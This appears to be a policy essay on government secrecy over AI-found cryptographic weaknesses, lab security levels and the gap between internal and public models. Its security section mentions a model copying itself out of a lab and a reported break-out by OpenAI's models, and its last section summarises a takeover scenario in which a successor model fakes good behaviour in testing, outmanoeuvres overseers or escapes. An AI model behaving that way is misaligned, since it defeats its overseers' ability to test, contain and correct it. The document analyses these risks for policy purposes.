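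On 29 September, five days after the news about Britain's testers, Trump and AI executives signed a voluntary accord that promised internal and external reviews of AI. *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (CBS News, 2026) describes the accord as a set of safety standards. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing". *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Zuckerberg pitched the idea to Trump at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping and then drafted the text. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

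## Cryptography: the disputes of the 1970s and the findings withheld in December 2026

The export order against Anthropic and the limits on GPT-5.6 restricted products. By the autumn of 2026, the government was also asking labs to hold back research in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. US officials had tried to restrain civilian researchers in that field in the late 1970s. They had little lasting success, for reasons that only partly apply to AI labs.

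### The letter, the secrecy orders and the voluntary review

Until the mid-1970s the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had few civilian competitors. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised RSA, a practical system of this kind.

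In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published and hosted much of the research on cryptography. He warned that sharing this research with foreigners without a licence might break the arms-export regulations, which covered encryption equipment and related technical data. Meyer wrote as a private member of the institute, but reporters soon learned that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own.

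The letter had no legal force, but universities took it seriously. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper for several months while lawyers considered the risk. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two papers on behalf of his graduate students, because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. The government did not prosecute anyone.

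The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave officials a stronger power. Under the Act, the Patent Office shows defence agencies any application whose publication might harm national security. If an agency asks for secrecy, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor not to disclose the invention, even if the inventor used no government money. In peacetime an order lasts a year, but the office can keep renewing it while the agency says the national interest requires secrecy. Inventors can claim compensation if they obey the order, but those who disobey can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

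In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device he had tried to patent. The order barred him from discussing the invention with colleagues. His university's chancellor protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order about two months later. Carl Nicolai and three other inventors received an order the same spring for a cheap voice scrambler. They also went to the press, and officials lifted the order in October.

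The Act could not stop a mathematician from publishing a paper without applying for a patent. The arms-export rules might have, but in May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the White House that using them to block such papers was unconstitutional. The office objected to any rule that made private researchers get permission before disclosing their cryptographic ideas.

Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in the same month as Meyer's letter, decided he needed the researchers' cooperation. In 1978 he gave an interview to the journal *Science*, which was unheard of for an NSA director. In a speech in January 1979 he warned that unrestrained publication could make it harder both to intercept foreign messages and to protect American ones. He also wanted legal authority over cryptography like the government's authority over born-secret nuclear data.

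Congress never gave him that authority. At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's lawyer. In February 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency would explain which passages worried it, and an advisory committee would consider disputes, but authors could publish anyway. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would discourage research that companies and citizens needed to protect their own data. The NSA reviewed papers during the 1980s but asked for few changes, and some researchers refused to take part.

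### Why control weakened

The NSA had little power over researchers abroad. In January 1987 the Patent Office ordered Shamir and two colleagues to keep an identification scheme secret, although they had invented it in Israel and already presented it at conferences. The government withdrew the order within weeks. Secrecy also failed in the United States in 1989. After the NSA objected to Xerox's plan to publish a paper on new ciphers, someone gave the paper to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

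Commercial demand probably did more to weaken control. Banks had needed encryption since the 1970s, and by the mid-1990s online sellers needed it too. Export rules stopped American companies from selling strong encryption abroad, so Netscape offered foreigners a version of its web browser with weaker encryption. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The rules were costing American companies sales to foreigners, who bought strong encryption elsewhere.

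President Clinton moved most encryption off the arms-export list in 1996, and in January 2000 his administration dropped most of the remaining limits on selling it abroad. Later that year the US government chose a cipher designed by two Belgians as its new standard.

### What the courts settled

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him it counted as a munition and he needed an export licence. He sued in 1995. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code, the form in which people write and read programs, is speech. She later ruled that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on it. In May 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her ruling by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials could refuse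 a licence without clear standards or prompt review by a court, but it did not decide that all software is speech.

The court withdrew this opinion within five months so that a larger panel could rehear the case, though people often cite it as settled law. The government then relaxed its rules, and the appeals court sent the case back to Patel. She dismissed it in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work.

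The strongest surviving ruling comes from the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for four states including Ohio and Michigan. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) it held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that national security can sometimes outweigh that protection. It left a lower court to examine the licensing rules. So no surviving appeals court ruling from these cases bars the government from requiring a licence to publish encryption code, and the Supreme Court never took up the question. A mathematical result written in English has a stronger claim to protection than code, and model weights, as Mark and Scher argued, have a weaker one.

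### The findings of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing its models' findings. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. The attacks did not affect systems in use.

Labs were also reporting more sensitive progress in private. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) writes that talks with the administration began that summer, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, says that all three companies paused the work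 at the NSA's request. Anthropic had held off since October, and Google's research had almost stopped in November.

The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to resist attack by quantum computers. In its release, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA, and CISA said in a joint statement that day that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

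Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed this the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms currently in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The centre had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness.

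On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

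The NSA may go further. The Reuters sources said it had sent the labs proposed rules under which people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and the NSA would see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Mark and Scher found no existing power to classify research that a lab funds itself, so the NSA may have to rely on consent or on the Commerce Department's export controls.

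These proposals are the closest the government is known to have come to making a frontier lab's research secret. They would restrict who may study a question, whereas the government's earlier measures restricted who could use a finished model. VandeHei also reports that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If so, the NSA has restricted releases without the public knowing.

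### Academics then, AI labs now

In the 1970s the people who made the discoveries wanted to publish them. Their careers depended on it, and universities and newspapers supported them. In 2026 the discoverers worked for companies and used models unavailable to outsiders, and the companies told the government first. The companies, at least formally, decided to withhold the details, in consultation with officials. The government asked for the search for more weaknesses to stop.

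The Reuters sources described frustration among AI researchers and cryptographers. One said that some foreign cryptographers might see their own findings classified and lose access to them, much as Davida had. The companies also hinted at disagreement. Their joint statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Altman sounded happier with the arrangement, saying on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that it should settle "who sees what when".

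IBM's conduct in the 1970s is a closer precedent than Davida's case. While designing the cipher that became the federal standard in 1977, its researchers found a powerful, general method of attacking ciphers. They made their own design resistant to it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. Academics in Israel published it around 1990, about 16 years after IBM had found it. Public-key cryptography stayed secret for less time. British government mathematicians worked it out between 1970 and 1974 and did not disclose it, but the Stanford and MIT teams had reinvented it by 1977.

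Few people outside governments were studying cryptography in the early 1970s. The 2026 findings will probably be easier to repeat, because a lab with enough computing power can set a similar model to work on the problem, and every lab now knows there are weaknesses to find. Two companies succeeded within months of each other, which also suggests that the findings will be easier to repeat, although the companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses.

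How long the secret will last therefore depends largely on how far behind other labs are. One of the Reuters sources cited estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, quotes an estimate that Chinese open-weight models will make the same discoveries in six to nine months. His own guess is about 12 months.

Repairs will take longer than that. A secrecy order in the 1970s could last indefinitely, whereas the companies seem to be keeping quiet to protect systems until their owners replace the weak cryptography, though nobody has announced an end date. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own by mid-2027. But *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports a 2030 deadline for US federal agencies, and Britain wants its highest-priority systems done by the end of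 that year. On any of these estimates, a Chinese lab that looked for the weaknesses could find them well before then.

A year of secrecy could still protect a lot of people. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that most ordinary users will get it through automatic updates. The systems still exposed would be those that are slow to replace, such as old industrial equipment.

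### Temporary secrecy as a model for AI research

Secrecy about these weaknesses is easier to justify than most because post-quantum replacements already exist. Officials can tell everyone to install them without saying exactly what is wrong with the old algorithms. As more systems switch, the weaknesses become less useful to attackers and there is less reason to hide them.

Even so, the vagueness has drawbacks. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that people who do not know what is broken will panic and rush their upgrades, which costs more than a planned change and can take important systems offline. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, is more sympathetic to delay and argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting.

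The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. An upgrade doesn't protect messages that a spy agency has already intercepted and stored, so a weakness can remain useful to code-breakers after everyone has stopped using the algorithm. The agency could have reasons to keep the methods secret long after the repairs are done. Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew of the weaknesses before the labs did, which only people with access to classified information can answer.

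No repair or update can make a better AI training method less useful to a rival, so the reason for hiding it lasts until the rival has it. A promise to keep such a method secret "until systems are safe" would therefore set no limit. Officials who wanted temporary secrecy for AI research would have to choose an end date and justify it by the value of the lead over rivals.

The cryptography model does suit some AI findings, those about flaws that labs can fix, such as a jailbreak that works on many companies' models. The discoverer could tell the affected labs, give them time to respond and then publish, as security researchers have long done with flaws in ordinary software. Such findings will be a small part of what automated research produces.

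Pausing research is harder to defend than withholding findings. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, welcomes caution about disclosure but distinguishes it from slowing discovery, because people come to trust algorithms that survive attempts to break them. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without a commercial interest would say the same. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, adds that limiting the search for weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed to attack.

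Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Mowshowitz disagrees, and thinks governments can largely suppress this sort of work in practice. He estimates that the pause gains between a few months and a year or two, but warns that defenders will not know what is about to break. He adds that because general AI progress continues, many weaknesses could turn up quickly when somebody resumes the search. The history supports Soghoian over a decade or more, but Mowshowitz is probably right over a year, because only a few companies now have models good enough for the search, and the three leading ones have stopped it.

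Altman called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government has a strong interest in it. The NSA has broken codes for more than 70 years and employs people who can judge a new result, while no agency has comparable experience of training frontier models. But the proposed rules would be easy to extend, because a lab that had cleared its staff and was used to showing the NSA its findings could do the same for research on AI itself. Some people already want this. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Miyazono, who says he will believe that Washington understands AI when it requires clearances for "any capabilities research", meaning all work that makes models more powerful.

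## Protecting automated research inside the labs: security mandates and their limits

If all capabilities research required clearances, a lab could still sell its models, but the requirement would change who could work there and how they worked. Like most security mandates, it would mainly burden researchers.

Automated research gives labs a stronger reason to accept the inconvenience of strict security. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted rules for protecting a lab from the world's most capable spies. One primary use case is "an AI lab approaching fully automated AI R&D". They argue that at this stage a frontier model is worth more to its owner for internal research than for serving customers. Rival states would then want to steal the model, or to sabotage the lab so that it could not use it.

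### What a thief could take

The weights of a frontier model are large files, so a lab can keep them on a few guarded servers and limit how fast data can leave. If the weights take up a terabyte and the lab's outgoing connection carries 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who secretly took over the whole connection would need about 116 days to copy them. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit of this kind, which would still work if other defences failed.

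A page describing a new training method would take a fraction of a second to send over the same connection, and someone could also carry the method out in their head. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a research organisation that advises on security policy, call such methods "algorithmic insights" in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They report that better methods bring a gain of about threefold a year, close to Aschenbrenner's estimate. Some of the most valuable insights are short. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that someone could leak an idea like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a conversation at a party.

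A stolen insight is useful for longer than stolen weights, because a rival can apply it to every model it builds afterwards. But the rival benefits only if it has the chips, data and engineers to use the insight, or can sell it to someone who does.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights. The workshop's experts worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference. Some also worried about the labs' own AI tools, since a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might show researchers material from projects they are not allowed to see.

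Automated research could make this problem worse, because an AI researcher is more useful if it can read everything, while good security would show it only what each task requires. Automation could also help, since fewer people would need to know the methods. But the model itself might try to copy itself out of the lab. Thiergart and colleagues count this as a kind of insider threat, but the first draft of their standard has no measures aimed specifically at it. The July break-out by OpenAI's models suggests that labs need such measures soon.

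### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels for model weights, each matched to a stronger attacker than the last. The 2026 RAND report uses the same attackers and adds measures for protecting insights.

| Level | An attacker it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds to protect insights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A hobbyist who tries the same attack on thousands of targets | Software that detects intruders on important devices |
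| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Encrypted devices; teams share sensitive work only with people who need it |
| 3 | A criminal gang or a disgruntled employee | Secrecy labels on documents; no personal devices for research; monitoring for unusual behaviour by staff |
| 4 | A foreign intelligence agency on a routine operation | Networks cut off from the internet; travel rules; staff report their relationships |
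| 5 | A leading power on one of its few top-priority operations | Cleared staff; no remote work; housing on site |

The top two levels differ in how high a priority the operation is for the attacker. Level 4 should stop the kind of operation that the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 times a year. For level 5, Thiergart and colleagues imagine the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Even at that level, under RAND's definition, a lab only has to be able to claim "plausibly" that it would stop most such operations. The levels are based on expert judgement, so a lab that adopts every measure on the list may still have its weights stolen.

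Current security seems to be well below this. IFP wrote in August 2026 that AI companies cannot currently stop well-resourced state attackers from stealing model weights, which would put the companies below level 4. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. RAND's level 2 for weights allows them only on servers, so a lab where this happens would not meet even that level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers may already have most of the level 1 and 2 measures for protecting insights.

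Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic helped with the draft level 5 standard, but they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The task force behind it wants labs to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. If a government ordered level 5 before then, a lab could not comply quickly, and would have to either stop using the model or keep using it for months with weaker protection.

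### What the highest levels would cost

The protected network in the draft standard has no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights stay in smaller enclosures, each in a single building. These enclosures run only code the lab has tested and signed. Training a model, running it and studying its internal workings all require direct access to the weights, so they have to happen inside the enclosures. Anything too large for an enclosure's outgoing connection travels on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

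These rules would slow experiments. Researchers often change their code many times a day, and each change to code that touches the weights would need testing and a signature. Outside data would stay in isolation until it passed software screening and human review, in case an attacker had planted something to corrupt the model. Agents could run many experiments elsewhere on the protected network, under looser rules. But the faster agents work, the more time they would lose waiting for human approval.

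Staff would give up a lot of freedom under RAND's higher security levels. Level 4 measures include reviewing employees' publications and social media, and requiring them to take holidays so that colleagues can notice anything odd while they are away. At level 5, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this particularly hard for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

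Strict vetting could also exclude many foreign researchers. American security clearances normally go only to citizens. The draft standard replaces them with a company's own checks, including interviews with employees and their references, so a foreigner could pass. But Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting would stop the best spies. If labs had to rely on government clearances instead, many of their researchers could permanently lose access to the best models, which Anthropic's foreign staff lost briefly in June.

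Whether security is worth a slowdown depends on how much it reduces the chance of theft. IFP puts the American lead over China at about eight months. If security slowed American labs by a quarter, they would make nine months' worth of progress in a year and lose three months of their lead. If a theft would wipe out all eight months, that security is worth having only if it cuts the chance of a theft that year by more than about 38 percentage points. With a 10% slowdown, the cut needs to be only 15 points. A thief short of chips would gain less than eight months, which weakens the case for security, while the risk of sabotage strengthens it.

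The experts RAND consulted disagreed about this trade-off, though neither side denied the threat or the drawbacks of strict measures. Only one of the 20 was listed as an expert in AI research, so the workshop is better evidence about how spies work than about how much research time a lab would lose.

Money is a smaller obstacle. IFP cites a RAND estimate of $37–50 million for a small pilot data centre that could run models at security level 4 or 5, and $277–345 million for a larger one. The time needed is harder to reduce. Thiergart and colleagues find that the security features in current AI chips fall short of what level 5 requires, and that chipmakers take years to develop new ones. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level.

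### Why security tends to widen the internal-public gap

A lab that adopted level 5 for its best model would probably sell that model later, or to fewer people, even if no official asked it to. The model would sit on a network with no outside connection, so to serve customers the lab would have to build a guarded channel out of the network or copy the weights to commercial data centres, which would need the same protection. It would be easier to sell an older or smaller model from ordinary data centres and keep the best one inside for research. If Thiergart and colleagues are right that the best model is worth more to the lab for research than for sale, the lab would lose little by waiting to sell it.

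They also treat a protected model's answers as assets to guard, because rivals can use them for distillation. A lab that took this seriously would restrict its customers as well as its staff. Outsiders would also know less about the gap, because researchers share less about their work when they need permission to publish or travel.

A lab can, however, guard a model's weights closely and still sell access to it online. The 2024 RAND report covered this case, along with models running on a customer's own premises, so it did not equate protecting weights with keeping a model off the market.

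The counterargument is right in principle, but at level 5 the connection limits how many users a lab can serve. The connection in the earlier example, at 100 kilobytes a second, could carry 25 answers of 4,000 characters every second, or about two million a day. That is plenty for a few hundred banks and software companies, but far too little for a consumer product with hundreds of millions of users. If the lab opened more sites, each with its own copy of the weights and its own connection, a thief who broke into ten of them could take a tenth of the weights from each and finish in about 12 days. A faster connection would also speed up theft.

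A lab could probably sell to selected customers under level 5 security, but not yet to everyone. Lower levels leave much more room for ordinary sales. An official who wants models to be both secure and widely used could require level 3 or 4 for models on sale and reserve level 5 for the few models that do most of a lab's research.

### What existing law requires

No known government action has restricted automated AI research itself. The June export order came closest, because it stopped Anthropic's foreign staff from using two models for any purpose, including research. The NSA's request concerned only cryptography, not AI research in general. The reported limits on staff access during the 30-day review would slow some research, but only as a side effect.

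Laws that California and New York passed in 2025 do cover internal use, but thinly. Kwon and Casper explain that both laws require confidential quarterly summaries of the risks but do not define terms such as "extensively", on which a company's duties depend. Officials do not see the test results behind the summaries, and no independent party checks them. Both laws also require labs to publish safety frameworks that apply to internal models, but according to IFP, the frameworks need not disclose anything specific to automated research, and neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-out.

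The European Union's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those built and used only for scientific research. A lab could argue that its automated researcher is exempt, although the exemption is harder to claim if the same model also writes code for the lab's products. The EU requires detailed reports when a company puts a model on the market.

Kwon and Casper also point out that companies can keep changing an internal model because no customer needs a stable version. A quarterly summary may therefore describe a model that has since improved a lot. These laws make internal research somewhat more visible to officials but only a little more visible to the public.

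### The Institute for Progress recommendations

IFP's August proposals would make research easier to follow and help protect weights from theft. CAISI and the NSA would issue guidelines for reaching security level 4 or 5. Agencies would also build a secure computing cluster for sensitive government work, where labs could move very sensitive weights "if the situation demands it". IFP intends the cluster as protection, but officials could also use it to hold a private model that they wanted out of circulation.

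IFP also wants intelligence agencies to help labs monitor their software, keep information in separate compartments and mislead spies. These measures would make research methods more secret without limiting what the labs research.

IFP asks labs to voluntarily publish how much research they delegate to AI, how they divide their computing power between research and customers, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. It wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require disclosure only of how labs manage risks, what incidents they have had, and how they intend their models to behave.

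A lab might object that such figures help competitors. IFP replies that the leading American and Chinese companies probably already know most of the general science, and it would let labs withhold new breakthroughs. This is a reasonable line, since a rival can't build a lab's internal model just from knowing that it is six months ahead. Spies could use the figures to choose which lab to target, but foreign intelligence services presumably know that already.

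### The bills in Congress

On 16 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking the Senate for binding safety standards and more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". By early December Congress had three main proposals to consider, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

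The FRONTIER Act would apply to internal research mainly through reporting requirements. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to IFP, the July version would require labs to explain publicly how they decide whether to use a model internally, send the Commerce Department confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, adds that the government could suspend a model's development as well as its deployment.

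Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The revised bill relies on independent organisations to evaluate models and sets no binding federal safety standards. If it keeps the July reporting rules, internal research will become more visible, but mostly to the Commerce Department.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a lab releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as putting the Trump administration's current practice into law. Independent organisations would evaluate the models, so the government would learn more about them. But the requirement would do little to limit internal research, because a lab would not need approval for a model it never releases. It could also widen the gap between labs' internal models and public ones while labs waited for approval.

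The SAFE AI Act would reach furthest into the labs. Its discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had earlier published an outline, on 19 November, that included civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy is the Act's only Republican backer.

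CAISI could also impose rules that control the pace of AI research rather than keep it secret. It could make labs set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to developing frontier models, and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

The SAFE AI Act would make internal research much more visible to the government, but not necessarily to anyone else. An evaluator inside a lab is one more person a foreign spy could recruit, so a lab at level 4 or 5 would want evaluators who have security clearances and could not discuss what they saw. Officials would then know about a strategically important model long before the public did. They could use that knowledge to slow dangerous research or to keep a valuable model off the market.

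An incident-reporting bill introduced in June addresses automated research more directly. IFP reports that labs would have to tell the government when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. This requirement would not limit the model's use.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force has also given frontier labs until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. How much the auditors reveal about automated research will depend on whether labs let them examine internal models and publish their findings.

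The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. If the president signed the act on 1 January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for a full automated AI researcher.

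## What a delay in release does once AI speeds up AI research

If a government delays a model's sale but the lab can still use the model for research, the lab's researchers gain an advantage over everyone else. The size of that advantage depends on how quickly models are getting better at research.

### The insiders' advantage

A model's uplift is the factor by which it multiplies the speed of research. With an uplift of 3, a team does in one month what would take it three months without AI. Let U(t) be the uplift from a lab's best internal model at time t, and suppose the lab sells every model after a delay d. Outsiders then have the model that the lab was using at time t − d, so insiders work faster than outsiders by this factor:

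U(t) / U(t − d)

If uplift grows at a steady exponential rate g, the ratio equals e^(gd), which does not depend on t. For example, if uplift doubles every six months, a three-month delay makes insiders about 1.4 times as fast as outsiders, and will still do so in five years. If the growth rate rises, the ratio rises too, because the same delay covers more doublings. Once uplift doubles every month, a three-month delay makes insiders eight times as fast. Outsiders are still three months behind, but the lab does much more research in those months.

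Automated research is the main reason to expect the growth rate to rise, since each model helps build the next. Nardo (2026) uses this reasoning in *Model access for third-parties* to argue that safety researchers outside the labs need the labs' best models. Nardo took the uplift figures below from a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The ratios follow from those figures.

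| Date and forecast milestone | Insiders' uplift | Outsiders' uplift, three-month delay | Ratio | Outsiders' uplift, six-month delay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028: AI automates coding | 2.8 | about 2 | 1.4 | about 1.5 | 1.9 |
| February 2029: AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 84 | 9 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 25 |
| May 2029: superintelligence | 1,700 | 84 | 20 | 9 | 189 |

Between November 2028 and February 2029, uplift rises from 9 to 84, doubling about every four weeks. At that pace, a two-week delay would give insiders the same advantage that a three-month delay gave them in June 2028. A 30-day government review, the longest Executive Order 14409 allows, would make insiders about 1.1 times as fast as outsiders in June 2028, 2.1 times in February 2029 and 2.7 times in May 2029. A review period that looks harmless when Congress or the White House sets it could therefore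 give insiders a large advantage two years later.

### How far to trust the numbers

All the uplift figures are forecasts, and Nardo put question marks on the two for outsiders in June 2028. Nardo also thinks the table overstates the gap, because outsiders will often work in fields where AI helps less than in software research.

The dates are already outdated. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave mid-2028 as Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding, which matches the table's first row. But in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect 2027 to bring an AI researcher that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their summer forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that research would speed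 up as much by November as METR's findings imply. The forecasting model predicted too little progress for 2026, but that does not show that it is right about how steeply uplift will climb later.

A simpler calculation gives much smaller ratios. The AI Futures Project's summer update also described a version in which AI currently doubles the speed of coding, and the gain over coding without AI doubles every five months. A three-month delay would then make insiders about 1.2 times as fast as outsiders today, and the ratio would rise but level off near 1.5. The ratios of 9 and 20 therefore depend on growth accelerating sharply after AI has automated coding, which nobody has yet observed.

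Anthropic's staff surveys fall in between. The same update reports that employees put their coding speedup at 1.25 times with a model from September 2025 and at 4 times with Mythos Preview seven months later. By these estimates, someone still using the September model in April would have coded 3.2 times slower than Anthropic's employees, which works out at about 1.6 times slower for a three-month delay. But these are self-reports about coding alone, and the first survey covered heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool. As Cotra explained, research as a whole speeds up less than labour does, because experiments also need computing power.

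### Nardo's prediction and the models released since

Nardo published the essay on 1 July 2026, while GPT-5.6 was still limited to approved customers. Nardo predicted that the government would make it increasingly hard for labs to release models. Nardo expected Mythos-level models to reach the public within weeks, but thought they might be the last generation that almost anyone could buy. In the comments, Nardo put the chance of this at "Maybe 10%?" Nardo also thought it more likely than not that labs would build superintelligence before they widely sold an AI researcher better than human researchers.

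The 10% scenario has not happened. Fable 5 came back on the day the essay appeared, and GPT-5.6 went on general sale eight days later. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that Fable 5.1 was generally available. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November at a lower price than Fable 5.1.

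The broader prediction of tighter limits has been more accurate. Only vetted partners could use Mythos 5.1, and in September the White House asked labs to delay British testers' access to new models. Organisations still have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But Fable 5.2 is the same model with more safeguards, so its customers have the strongest model Anthropic sells for most work outside cybersecurity and biology.

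Nardo also expected the delays to grow, mainly because governments move slowly. The public evidence is too limited to check this. Anthropic's staff had Mythos for 15 weeks before Fable 5 came out, and OpenAI's staff had Astra for at least 27 days before its release. No lab has announced a superhuman AI researcher, so the prediction about them remains untested.

One commenter was very surprised by the idea of a last public generation, and asked how labs could keep their revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. Nardo answered that more customers could adopt existing models, that labs could give investors private demonstrations, and that the government could pay them. Labs could also move into other businesses, including ones where they use the models themselves.

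The commenter's objection is strong for now. The AI Futures Project found that the leading lab's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, and estimated that the index was rising by 15 points a year. If that relationship held, a lab that always sold its models three months late would earn about 56% of what it otherwise would. The loss would probably be smaller, because revenue does not depend only on capability, and customers could not switch to a better American model if every American lab faced the same delay. But even a much smaller loss would give labs good reason to fight long delays, at least until they can earn more by using their best models than by selling them.

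### The case against delaying release alone

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the AI Futures Project's notes blog, argues more generally against delay. Written four months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos, it raises the concern that well-meant safety measures are widening the gap between internal and public models. It tentatively recommends that nobody delay a model's release unless they also slow its development and internal use.

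In the essay's takeover scenario, a lab uses a model internally to automate its research, and that model builds a successor strong enough to seize power once the lab releases it. By the time of a safety test just before release, the earlier model has largely determined the successor's goals. If the earlier model had goals that nobody intended, or served only a few people, the successor probably will too. The successor may also be capable enough to fake good behaviour in the test, outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or escape. Competition would add pressure to release it. The essay concludes that the time to intervene is before the lab hands its research over to the earlier model.

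This shows that testing before release is not enough. To show that delay does harm, the author also has to show that outsiders with good models would improve safety. The author argues that a wide gap leaves the public and politicians reacting to old models while a small group controls the new ones. It also leaves outside safety researchers with weaker AI to study and work with. By Nardo's figures, an outside researcher in February 2029 with a three-month delay would need more than nine months to do what a lab researcher does in one month.

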